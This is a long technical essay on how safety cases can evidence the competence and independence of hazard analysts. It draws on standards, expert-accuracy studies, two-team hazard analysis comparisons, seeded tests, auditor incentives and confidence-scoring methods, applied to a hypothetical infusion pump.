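The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and is about to be replaced. IEC (2026) lists the main changes in the third edition of Part 1, which include more detailed requirements on competence and levels of independence for those who check the work. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but the new edition was still listed as in development afterwards. Anyone writing a competence claim now should state which edition it follows.

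Clause 5.4.4 of ISO 26262-2 (ISO, 2018) covers competence management for road vehicles. According to a copy of the clause in ProcessOn's *Competence management*, a company must ensure that people have skills, competence and qualifications that match their responsibilities. The notes suggest a training programme and allow the company to count earlier experience, such as knowledge of the vehicle part in question and its surroundings. The company may set its own criteria for what is sufficient, with HSE's guidance as an example. It must also keep evidence of how it manages competence.

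British defence policy is stricter about timing. ASEMS Online's *Competence* (2017) requires staff with formally delegated safety responsibilities to demonstrate their competence before they take up the post, and to have it regularly assessed, monitored and recorded afterwards. In health IT, staff must be shown to be suitably qualified and experienced. Stavert-Dobson's *Evidencing a Competent Team* (2016) argues that a company should show objectively that someone has assessed the skills of those who built the safety case, so that senior managers and outsiders can justify their trust in it.

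A competence assessment depends on good criteria, but Generowicz reports that early users of competence standards struggled to write criteria that were specific, objective and not too reliant on the assessor's personal judgement. The levels in IET's *competency framework for independent safety assessors* illustrate the difficulty. A practitioner can work without supervision, while an expert also understands why people do things in a certain way, knows how systems have failed, and can work in novel situations. The last ability matters most for a new kind of system, but an assessor who has never seen such a system is poorly placed to judge whether someone has it.

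Criteria for hazard analysts also tend to cover how a person should carry out the analysis, but not how many hazards the person misses. The two defence contractors studied by Caseley and colleagues both had well-rated lead engineers, but their hazard lists differed.

### Whether status predicts accuracy

CVs, certificates and many assessments rely on the assumption that people with more experience and better qualifications and reputations perform better. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology.

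Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the meeting's topic. Each group then answered between five and ten factual questions in its own field. The researchers knew the answers from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases. For each question, participants wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then saw one another's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

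The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and in every workshop the ratings rose with years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between peer rating and accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from -0.12 to 0.47 in the second. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

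Despite these figures, status may still be of some use in predicting accuracy. No workshop had more than 25 participants, and a score based on ten questions or fewer depends heavily on luck, which weakens any correlation. Pooling the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, both in the expected direction and just short of statistical significance. If this relationship is real, status accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in measured accuracy. A company choosing between two analysts by reputation would then do slightly better than chance, which is not enough to support a claim in a safety case.

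Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, Burgman and William Sutherland say that studies in fields from geopolitics to ecology have also found that age, qualifications and years of experience do not explain how well experts predict events. Average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in all six workshops, and the group's average answer was generally about as good as, or better than, its most highly regarded member's.

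Experience produces skill in some jobs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, set out two conditions for this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must contain regular cues, and the person must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Weather forecasters meet both, because the next day's weather shows whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence in their judgement is a poor sign of its accuracy, and that professionals may not notice when a task in their job requires skill they lack.

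Hazard analysts rarely get prompt feedback on whether they have missed a hazard. An analyst who overlooks one may hear nothing for years, and may have changed employer by the time a patient is hurt. If the hazard never causes an accident, the analyst never learns of it. An analyst can therefore spend twenty years doing HAZOPs and learn to run meetings smoothly, because colleagues react to that at once, without getting better at finding hazards.

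Estimating a quantity also differs from finding a hazard. Burgman and colleagues told their experts what to estimate, whereas nobody tells a hazard analyst which hazard to consider. A reviewer can mark a wrong estimate because it is written down, but an overlooked hazard does not appear in the analysis. The tasks are closest when a team scores how likely or severe a hazard is after finding it. The workshops therefore do not establish that highly regarded analysts miss as many hazards as anyone else, but they do remove the grounds for assuming that these analysts miss fewer. Anyone who relies on an analyst's reputation then needs evidence about hazard identification itself.

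### Two teams, one system

Researchers can gather evidence of competence by asking two qualified teams to analyse the same system separately. In 2009, two teams at different hospitals in one English NHS trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can harm patients if the dose is wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber describe how they recruited the teams from several professions in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), and Westgard summarises their original comparison in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012). Each team listed about 50 ways in which the process could fail, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams didn't agree on the five most important failures. One team listed 21 causes and the other 32, with 10 in common.

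Between them, the two teams found about 83 different failures. Each team found 50 of these, which is at most 60 per cent of all the failures, because any that both teams missed would lower the percentage. This assumes that every entry was a real failure and that the researchers matched the wording correctly.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran a similar comparison at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups, each made up of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service with the same facilitators. One group spent two hours using SWIFT, a structured brainstorming method, and listed 61 risks. The other spent up to six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72.

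Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 also appeared on the FMEA list, 11 partly did, and 33 did not. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of them fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Both lists largely omitted poor communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Even so, nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Analysts' satisfaction with their own list is therefore poor evidence that it includes the most serious hazards.

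The groups differed in method and time as well as in membership, so the study cannot show how much of the mismatch came from the people. The participants knew the clinic well, but none had used hazard analysis methods before. The defence contractors, who employed experienced safety engineers, reached much higher agreement by the end of their project. Practice at hazard analysis may well make lists more alike, though one pair of contractors is weak evidence.

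A study in Sri Lanka appears to point the other way. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how one hospital dispensed medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and Anjalee and colleagues report that 69 of the 90 were common to both. The count is hard to interpret, because their table of results lists only 24 shared failures. All 13 team members were pharmacists in the same department and had attended the same safety workshop five months earlier, and one researcher led both teams' discussions. Teams this similar could agree on most hazards and overlook the same ones.

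Low overlap is a serious problem for any safety case that relies on one competent team. If two teams with similar qualifications produce different lists, their qualifications can't guarantee that either list is complete. A reviewer who had seen only one of the lists would have had as much reason to trust it as the other. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and sources of information, and this applies to the P4 too. The writer can still claim that the team was competent, but needs a second analysis, incident data, or a measured detection rate to claim that it probably found nearly everything.

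### A record on comparable systems

A track record is more informative than a CV when it includes results. To obtain such results, Shebl and colleagues searched the hospital trust's database for incidents with the two antibiotics between January 2006 and January 2009 and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two involved the wrong route, such as injection into muscle instead of a vein. The trust's database already contained this information, so someone with access could have corrected the largest gap without special expertise.

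Incident reports have gaps too, because staff don't report everything. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health professionals to review the results, but only three replied. One of them noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

The P4's writer could do the same for the HAZOP leader's three earlier pumps. For each pump, the writer would compare the hazard list the company first issued with later incident reports, recalls and safety-related design changes. If 30 different hazards had come to light in service and 26 were on the original lists, the writer could claim that analyses under the HAZOP leader had anticipated 26 of the 30. The leader would also get some of the feedback that her job normally lacks.

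The safety record of systems an analyst has worked on is easy to distort. A writer who chooses which pumps to include can leave out the worst one, so the claim should cover every system the person analysed in a stated period. The record also reflects the whole team's work, and a good one may be due more to a nurse who has since left than to the team's leader. A pump may also have a clean record only because few people have used it.

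### Tests with known answers

When analysts' track record is short or unsuitable, a company can test them on a task whose answers it already knows. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out the best-developed method of this kind, which is for experts who estimate quantities. The assessor asks the experts calibration questions whose answers the assessor knows and they do not, then uses their scores to decide how much weight to give each expert on the questions that matter.

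For each question, the expert gives three values: a low one, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below it; a middle one, with an even chance either way; and a high one, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is above it. These values create four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall into them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If *s* stands for the proportions that actually occur, the gap between the two is

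I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

If the expert is well calibrated, 2*N* × I(s, p) for *N* questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, if an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls below the range twice, above it twice, and in each middle interval three times, the score is about 0.10. If the truth instead falls in each middle interval five times, the score is about 0.55.

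An expert could avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds a second score that rewards narrow ones. The expert's weight is the product of this score and the calibration score, and is zero if calibration is below a set threshold. Burgman and colleagues based part of their workshop procedure on Cooke's methods.

A seeded test applies the same idea to hazard identification. Analysts work on a system with known hazards that the organiser withholds from them, and the organiser records how many they find. For the P4 team, it might run as follows:

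1. The organiser picks an older pump, the P2, that nobody on the team has worked on, and collects hazards that came to light through incidents, recalls and later reviews.
2. The organiser removes these hazards from the documents, then fixes the list of hazards and the rules for what counts as a match before the test begins.
3. The team analyses the P2 with the same method, the same kinds of document and the same time per function as it will have for the P4.
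4. Two markers who did not take part separately compare the team's list with the withheld hazards.
5. The organiser records the hazards found, the hazards missed, and the number of entries that the markers reject as unreal.

Two markers are necessary because matching takes judgement. When two researchers in Potts and colleagues' study first compared the SWIFT and FMEA lists, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), and they had to add a category for partial matches. The rejected entries matter because a team could find every withheld hazard by listing everything imaginable, and the engineers would then waste months on hazards that don't exist.

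Suppose the organiser withholds 20 hazards and the team finds 15. The detection rate is 75 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 51 to 91 per cent. A team with a true rate of 51 per cent would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 15 or more, and a team with a true rate of 91 per cent would have about the same chance of finding 15 or fewer. The result is therefore consistent with both an excellent team and one that misses nearly half the hazards. Even if the team found all 20, its true rate could be as low as 83 per cent. With 60 hazards found out of 80, the interval would narrow to about 64 to 84 per cent.

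The estimate for the P4 is also uncertain. If the team lists 40 hazards for the P4 at a detection rate of 75 per cent, the pump has about 53 hazards (40 / 0.75), and the team has missed about 13. At the ends of the interval, the number missed is about 4 or about 39. These figures assume that the P4's hazards are as easy to find as the P2's, which is doubtful if the P4 has functions that the P2 lacked.

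The breakdown by type may be more useful than the total:

| Type of hazard | Withheld | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9 | 9 |
| Electrical and mechanical | 6 | 5 |
| Wireless remote control | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

Four of the five misses involve the remote control. The sample is tiny, but it gives the company a good reason to add a radio-security engineer before the P4 HAZOP. The pattern also shows that the interval above is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 20 hazards as independent trials, while a team that knows nothing about radio will tend to miss all the wireless ones together.

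Such tests take a lot of staff time. Westgard cites an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical FMEA in healthcare takes 96 staff hours, and a full-length test could take as long as the real analysis. A company might therefore test its analysts once a year, or use only one part of an older product. It would also have to guard against misleadingly good scores. Analysts may try harder when they know someone is marking them. A manager may run the test three times and report the best result. The organiser may choose hazards that are easy to think of.

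Somebody has also already found the withheld hazards, so the score is an uncertain guide to hazards of a new kind. The writer should therefore state the result narrowly: "In February 2026, the P4 HAZOP team found 15 of 20 hazards withheld from the P2 documents, including one of five wireless hazards." To repeat the test in 2027, the company will need a different pump, because the team will remember the answers.

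## Gathering evidence of independence

A seeded test measures how many hazards the P4 team can find. It is weak evidence of whether the team would report a hazard that might delay the launch, because the analysts know during a test that a marker has the answers, and nobody has the answers for the real pump. The writer therefore needs separate evidence that the people who drew up or checked the hazard list had little reason to leave anything out.

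### Six ties that "independent" may deny

Suppose the P4's maker hires a consultancy to check the list. The consultancy has its own staff and managers, and none of its engineers attended the HAZOP. But it gets 40 per cent of its income from the maker and hopes to win the work on the next pump. Its founder still holds shares in the maker from an earlier job there, and the engineer who does the check learned HAZOP on the maker's course.

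| Tie to the work or its developer | How it could affect the check | Record that would reveal it | The consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person as the author | People overlook their own omissions | Names in the hazard log and HAZOP minutes | Free |
| Same manager as the author | The manager can reward silence | Organisation chart on the date of the check | Free |
| Same employer | The checker's job depends on the product's success | Employment contract | Free |
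| Pay or future work from the developer | A strict report may cost the next contract | Fee terms, and the client's share of the checker's income | Tied |
| Shares in the developer | A delay may lower their value | Signed declaration of interests | Tied |
| Same training and assumptions | The checker misses what the team missed | Work history and training records | Tied |

The consultancy could truthfully call itself an independent firm even though it has a stake in the outcome. Financial and management ties can make a checker keep quiet about a hazard. Shared training can also prevent an honest checker from seeing the hazard, and a declaration of interests won't reveal this. To reduce that risk, the maker would have to choose a checker with a different background.

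The safety case should specify each tie it rules out. For the P4, the writer could claim that the engineer who verified the list on 2 April 2026 had written none of its entries, that she did not report to the P4's project manager, and that no part of her pay depended on the release date. Each of these claims could be false while the other two are true. Any remaining tie belongs in the confidence argument as an assurance deficit.

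### What the standards require

IEC 61508 has three grades of independence for people who assess functional safety: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The required grade depends partly on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and sets how reliably a safety function must work. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, two neighbouring grades are possible and the stricter one may be more appropriate, according to the table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. A complex or novel design, or little experience with similar designs, favours the stricter grade.

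Hazard analysis comes before anyone has set a SIL, so IEC provides a separate table for the overall phases of a project. The grade of independence in that table depends on how bad the consequences could be, from a minor injury to very many deaths.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has levels of independence from I0 to I3. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains that the independence required for the functional safety assessment rises with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. But the review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the ASIL. This is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL. If the review's independence depended on the ASIL, analysts who underrated a hazard would also weaken the check on their own work.

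| Grade | Who may do the check | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC independent person | Someone who took no part in the work and is not directly responsible for it | Author names, minutes and role descriptions |
| IEC independent department | Someone from a department separate from those that did the work | Dated organisation chart |
| IEC independent organisation | An organisation with separate management and resources | Contract, ownership records and budget |
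| ISO I0 and I1 | Someone other than the author (I0 recommends the check, I1 requires it) | Author and reviewer names |
| ISO I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior | Dated organisation chart |
| ISO I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product | Organisation chart, budget and list of people who can approve release |

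None of these definitions mentions shares or future contracts. A large company may even supply the "independent organisation" itself, if it has a skilled group with separate management and resources. Hiring an outside assessor does not guarantee independence. Intertek (2026), a testing company, offers both independent assessment for SIL 3 and above and reviews during a project. If one customer bought both, the assessors might have to judge work that their own colleagues had reviewed.

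The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, requires financial independence, because a developer who controls the budget could end the check early by diverting the funds. But a checker with an outside budget may still hope to be hired again. The study also recommends that checkers send their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time, which a reviewer can verify from the distribution list of the checkers' report.

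The assessment plan is useful evidence because the assessors write it before they have any findings. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), IEC 61511 requires planners to consider the team's skills and level of independence. A plan that lists the team's ties as well as its level of independence would give a reader most of the information needed for the table of ties.

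### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that financial ties matter comes from pollution audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside body. The regulator certified the audit teams, whose members needed degrees in relevant subjects. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

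Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested different terms over two years. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. The other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was probably too little to cover the required measurements.
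3. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

The researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old terms and found that false reporting was common. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particles in the air, while the repeat readings put 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay just under the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

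The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result.

Plants in the new scheme also responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 0.21 difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

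The main lesson for a safety case is that qualified outsiders may report falsely if the developer chooses and pays them, and that different terms of engagement can largely correct this. The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them together. Paying for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but that comparison was not randomised.

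The lesson applies less well to hazard analysts, because their job is different. An auditor measures a known pollutant, and another engineer can measure it again, but nobody has a true list of hazards to score an analyst against. Some of the auditors probably invented figures without taking a reading, whereas an analyst under pressure is more likely to agree that an awkward hazard is not credible. Better terms might prevent that, but they would not help the analyst think of a hazard in the first place.

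The P4's maker could still borrow from the Gujarat scheme. Its safety committee, rather than the project manager, could choose the checker. The committee could also agree a fixed fee in advance and have another analyst repeat the work on a few functions picked at random. This would be weaker than the Gujarat scheme because the maker would still be paying.

Finance offers some support, mostly from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings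 team. Neither study was an experiment, but they suggest that the commercial tie can matter more than the employer, since Griffin and Tang's two teams worked for the same agency.

### What distance costs

When checkers change frequently, more of their time goes to learning what they are checking. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor must spend time learning a client's books, so assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings. A new checker likewise has to learn how the P4 works before she can notice what is missing from its hazard list.

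The National Academies describe four arrangements for checking software, which trade independence for closeness:

- Classical: the checkers belong to a separate organisation and report to a part of the customer's organisation that is not developing the system. For the Trident submarine programme, one US Navy laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.
- Modified: the developer and the checker are separate companies, but the same organisation directs and pays both.
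- Internal: the checkers work for the developer under different managers.
- Embedded: the checkers report to the same level of management as the developers, share their checklists and attend their reviews.

Internal checkers have less to learn and cost less, but they share the developer's culture. The National Academies warn that this makes them prone to errors of omission, which in a hazard analysis means missing hazards. Embedded checkers may approve a bad group decision without realising it. Outside checkers avoid much of this, but the US Air Force found that the further they were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

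Outside checks can also be very short. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, describes a typical assessment as a few days' preparation by one or two people, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews. The assessors spot-check the main documents, including the HAZOP. The P4 team spent almost three weeks on its analysis. A visitor could confirm in an afternoon that the team had covered all three delivery modes, but would be unlikely to realise that a patient might connect the tube too early during priming. A safety case can then cite an independent check that had little chance of finding anything. The same problem arose with the independent adviser on the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

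The 61508 Association states that assessors need broad and deep knowledge of the work so that they can see what is missing, and that the most serious failures tend to be in areas nobody has addressed. Yet its suggested process has a contact on the project team gather the evidence for each item on the assessor's checklist. An assessor who reads only this evidence gets only the team's view of the project. The association also advises assessors to be less critical and more helpful if the team becomes defensive. This may get people talking, but it is risky advice for an assessor who hopes for another contract.

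The usual compromise is to have inside analysts draw up the list and outside checkers examine it. The safety case must then show that the inside analysts are competent to analyse this system, have enough time, and are protected against anyone deleting their findings without a recorded reason. It should not claim that they are independent, because they are not. It must also show that the outside checkers have none of the ties that the claim denies. The checkers need the competence to notice an omission, which is easy to forget because "independent" already sounds like a qualification. They also need enough time for the check and the right to choose which documents they read and whom they interview.

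The National Academies ask checkers to form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. On the P4, the checker could list the hazards of priming herself before opening the team's list. If she reads the team's list first, she will probably judge its entries and think less about what else could go wrong.

### What a second analysis adds

A company can extend this idea to the whole system by having two teams list its hazards separately. The second team may find hazards that the first missed, and the company can use the overlap between the lists to roughly estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

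Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 35, and 28 are common to both. The formula that Caseley and colleagues applied to the two defence contractors gives an estimated total of 50:

40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so if the total is about 50, they missed about 3. Multiplying the teams' miss rates gives the same answer. With a total of 50, A misses 20 per cent of hazards and B misses 30 per cent, so both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of the 50, which is 3.

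The figure of 3 is less exact than it looks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived the average number of missing items and the spread around it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers that each team found and *C* is the number in common, the average is

(*A* − *C* + 1)(*B* − *C* + 1) / (*C* − 2).

For the two teams, the estimated number of missing hazards is 13 × 8 / 26 = 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The same model gives roughly a 6 per cent chance that no hazards are missing and a 5 per cent chance that ten or more are.

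Even this range assumes that the teams work separately on the same version of the system, that every entry is a real hazard, and that somebody matches the two lists correctly. Caseley and colleagues had favourable conditions for their comparison, since their two contractors were rivals and had little reason to share drafts. One auditor matched the lists at the middle of the phase, and another matched them at the end without seeing the first one's results. The contractors gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and their ratings of two hazards differed by three grades, the gap between negligible and catastrophic. Differences in design explained some of the disagreements.

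Webster and Kemp say the key assumption is that all items are equally likely to be found. This is rarely true of hazards. In a system with 60 hazards, half of them easy to find and half hard, two teams might each find 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Each team would list about 36 hazards, with about 27 in common, and the formula would give a total of 48. Since the teams would have found 45 between them, this estimate implies that 3 are missing, when the true number is 15.

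### Shared blind spots

Hazards that neither team could see have no effect on the estimate. Suppose the system in the first example has ten more hazards, all involving a radio link, and both teams trained on pumps without one. Team A still finds 40 hazards and team B 35, with 28 in common. The estimated total therefore stays at 50 and the estimated number missing at 3, although about 13 are now missing.

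The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of nurses and the other of electrical engineers, each may easily find hazards that the other overlooks. The overlap will then be small and the formula will overestimate the total, even though the combined list may be very good. A company that wants a complete list should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, even if this makes the estimate harder to interpret.

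Software engineers have tried the method on a larger scale, using it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the software research evaluated different versions of the method, and that most of these evaluations recommended the version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. They also found that more experience of using the method in practice was needed.

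The estimates tend to be too low in software as well. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and proposes a correction based on past experience. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimate is then substantial. Few companies will pay for four separate hazard analyses. With two analyses, the writer should treat the estimate as a probable minimum for teams with similar backgrounds, not as evidence that only three hazards are missing.

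A large overlap between teams' findings can reassure people too much. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had different but equivalent expert teams run HAZOPs on the same unit at several sites. The findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. Equivalent teams are likely to miss the same things, so both would probably overlook more than the roughly one major scenario in 400 (0.05 × 0.05) expected if their misses were unrelated.

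A writer who cites a second analysis of the P4 should therefore report both the three counts and how the teams differed. Useful records show who was on each team, their work histories, the method and documents each team used, and when each team first saw the other's list. If nobody on either team had worked on a device with a radio link, the writer should state this beside the estimate in the safety case.

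## Deciding how much weight the claim can bear

The P4's safety case may contain CVs, minutes, declarations of interest and a test score, but the assessor still has to decide how much these raise confidence that the hazard list is complete. In *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*, Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006) count the stakeholders' experience among several secondary factors that influence an assessor's confidence, and observe that assessors often leave such factors implicit. An assessor who does so can easily give a long CV too much weight.

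### Would the evidence look different?

How much weight the evidence can bear depends on whether it would look different if the hazard list were incomplete. Certificates mostly would not, because the analysts earned them before they listed any hazards and would hold the same ones even if they missed the Bluetooth attack.

Bayes' theorem expresses the test in numbers. If C is the claim that the list is complete and E is the evidence, then

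odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

The fraction is how often the evidence accompanies complete lists divided by how often it accompanies incomplete ones. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends the logarithm of this fraction, a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good, for judging how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

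Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the P4 list is complete, and that well-qualified teams draw up 95 per cent of complete lists and 85 per cent of incomplete ones. Learning that the P4 team is well qualified then raises the assessor's confidence from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 per cent. A blind test, such as a seeded test, can raise it much further. If 80 per cent of teams with complete lists pass and 20 per cent of the others do, a pass raises confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

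| Evidence | Complete lists that have it | Incomplete lists that have it | Confidence if present | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-qualified team | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Pass in a blind test | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Pass in a test whose answers leaked | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |

The leaked test is no better as evidence than the qualifications, because most weak teams now pass it too. In the last column, finding that a team is well qualified adds only 3 percentage points, while finding that it is not subtracts 25, because almost every complete list comes from a qualified team. Qualifications are therefore much more useful as an entry requirement than as support for the list.

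More credentials do not strengthen the claim much. An assessor may multiply the fractions for several items only if each item adds new information. Even then, it would take thirteen items as weak as the one in the first row to outweigh one pass in the blind test. A degree, a certificate and a training record add much less new information than three separate items would, because the same people tend to have all three.

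Even odds may also be too high a starting point, because two teams' lists often differ. If the assessor starts at 20 per cent, the qualifications raise confidence to about 22 per cent and the blind test raises it to 50 per cent. Few companies will have measured these percentages, but a writer who has to estimate how many incomplete lists come with equally good CVs will find it harder to present the CVs as strong evidence.

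### Scoring a hazard log

Nair and colleagues use evidential reasoning to calculate confidence from many small judgements. This technique from decision theory lets an assessor leave part of a belief unassigned. In their example, the assessor scores independence and competence, two headings of their personnel pattern, by answering four questions from a railway checklist. Each answer has a grade from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("absolutely") and a level of confidence.

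| Question | Answer | Confidence | Belief in grades 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If independence is required, did someone other than the log's developer verify it? | Yes | 80% | [0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0] |
| 2. Is the team's manager identified, so that a reader can confirm the independence requirements are met? | Absolutely | 100% | [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] |
| 3. Are there records of who took part in hazard workshops, with name, organisation and role? | Maybe | 50% | [0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0] |
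| 4. Is there information on the competency of the personnel? | Yes | 80% | [0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0] |

The first two questions cover independence. With a weight of one half each, their answers combine as follows:

1. Each answer commits half of its belief and holds back the other half, because the other question has equal weight. Question 1 puts 0.4 on "yes" and 0.1 on doubt, and holds back 0.5. Question 2 puts 0.5 on "absolutely" and holds back 0.5.
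2. The assessor's software multiplies the two sets of numbers. "Yes" receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, "absolutely" receives 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.30, and doubt receives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
3. Of the remaining 0.45, 0.20 comes from pairing "yes" with "absolutely", which conflict, and 0.25 comes from the two halves held back. The software drops both amounts and divides the rest by 0.55.

The result for independence is [0, 0, 0, 0.364, 0.545], with 0.091 as doubt. The same steps give [0, 0, 0.231, 0.462, 0] for competence, with 0.308 as doubt. Combining the two headings, again with equal weights, gives a final distribution for the hazard log's trustworthiness of [0, 0, 0.099, 0.452, 0.281], with 0.168 as doubt.

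Nair and colleagues then express this distribution as one of five grades, which now run from Very Low to Very High. They take the median of the five numbers, 0.099, and report Medium confidence in the log because that number is in the Medium position. But the median of a distribution is the grade at which the running total reaches one half. The total is 0.099 at Medium and 0.551 at High, so the median is High. It stays High wherever the 0.168 of doubt goes. Even if all of it went to Very Low, the total would be only 0.267 at Medium and would pass one half at High.

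They also get the assessor's confidence in the assessment itself wrong. They report it as 9.9 per cent, or Very Low on their scale, but they define it as the sum of the beliefs, which is 83.2 per cent, or Very High.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), reproduced the whole distribution in a spreadsheet in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Their result confirms the arithmetic to three decimal places, but both of the words that a busy manager would read are wrong. They add that the procedure would always yield Medium, which is true if "median" means the middle entry in the list. A worthless hazard log would then get the same label as an excellent one. If "median" means the middle number by size, the label for [0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1] would be Very High, although most of the belief is lower. Anyone who relies on such a score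 should ask for the full distribution and check how the writer turned it into a word.

Correcting the label to High would not make the score trustworthy, because the questions are mostly about paperwork. Graydon and Holloway imagine two safety engineers whom everyone knows from long experience to be "hopelessly incompetent". One compiles the hazard log and the other verifies it independently. Their manager is on record, they have attended the workshops, and there is plenty of information on their competency, though it is all unfavourable. An assessor could answer "absolutely" to all four questions with full confidence, and the calculation would then put all the belief on Very High.

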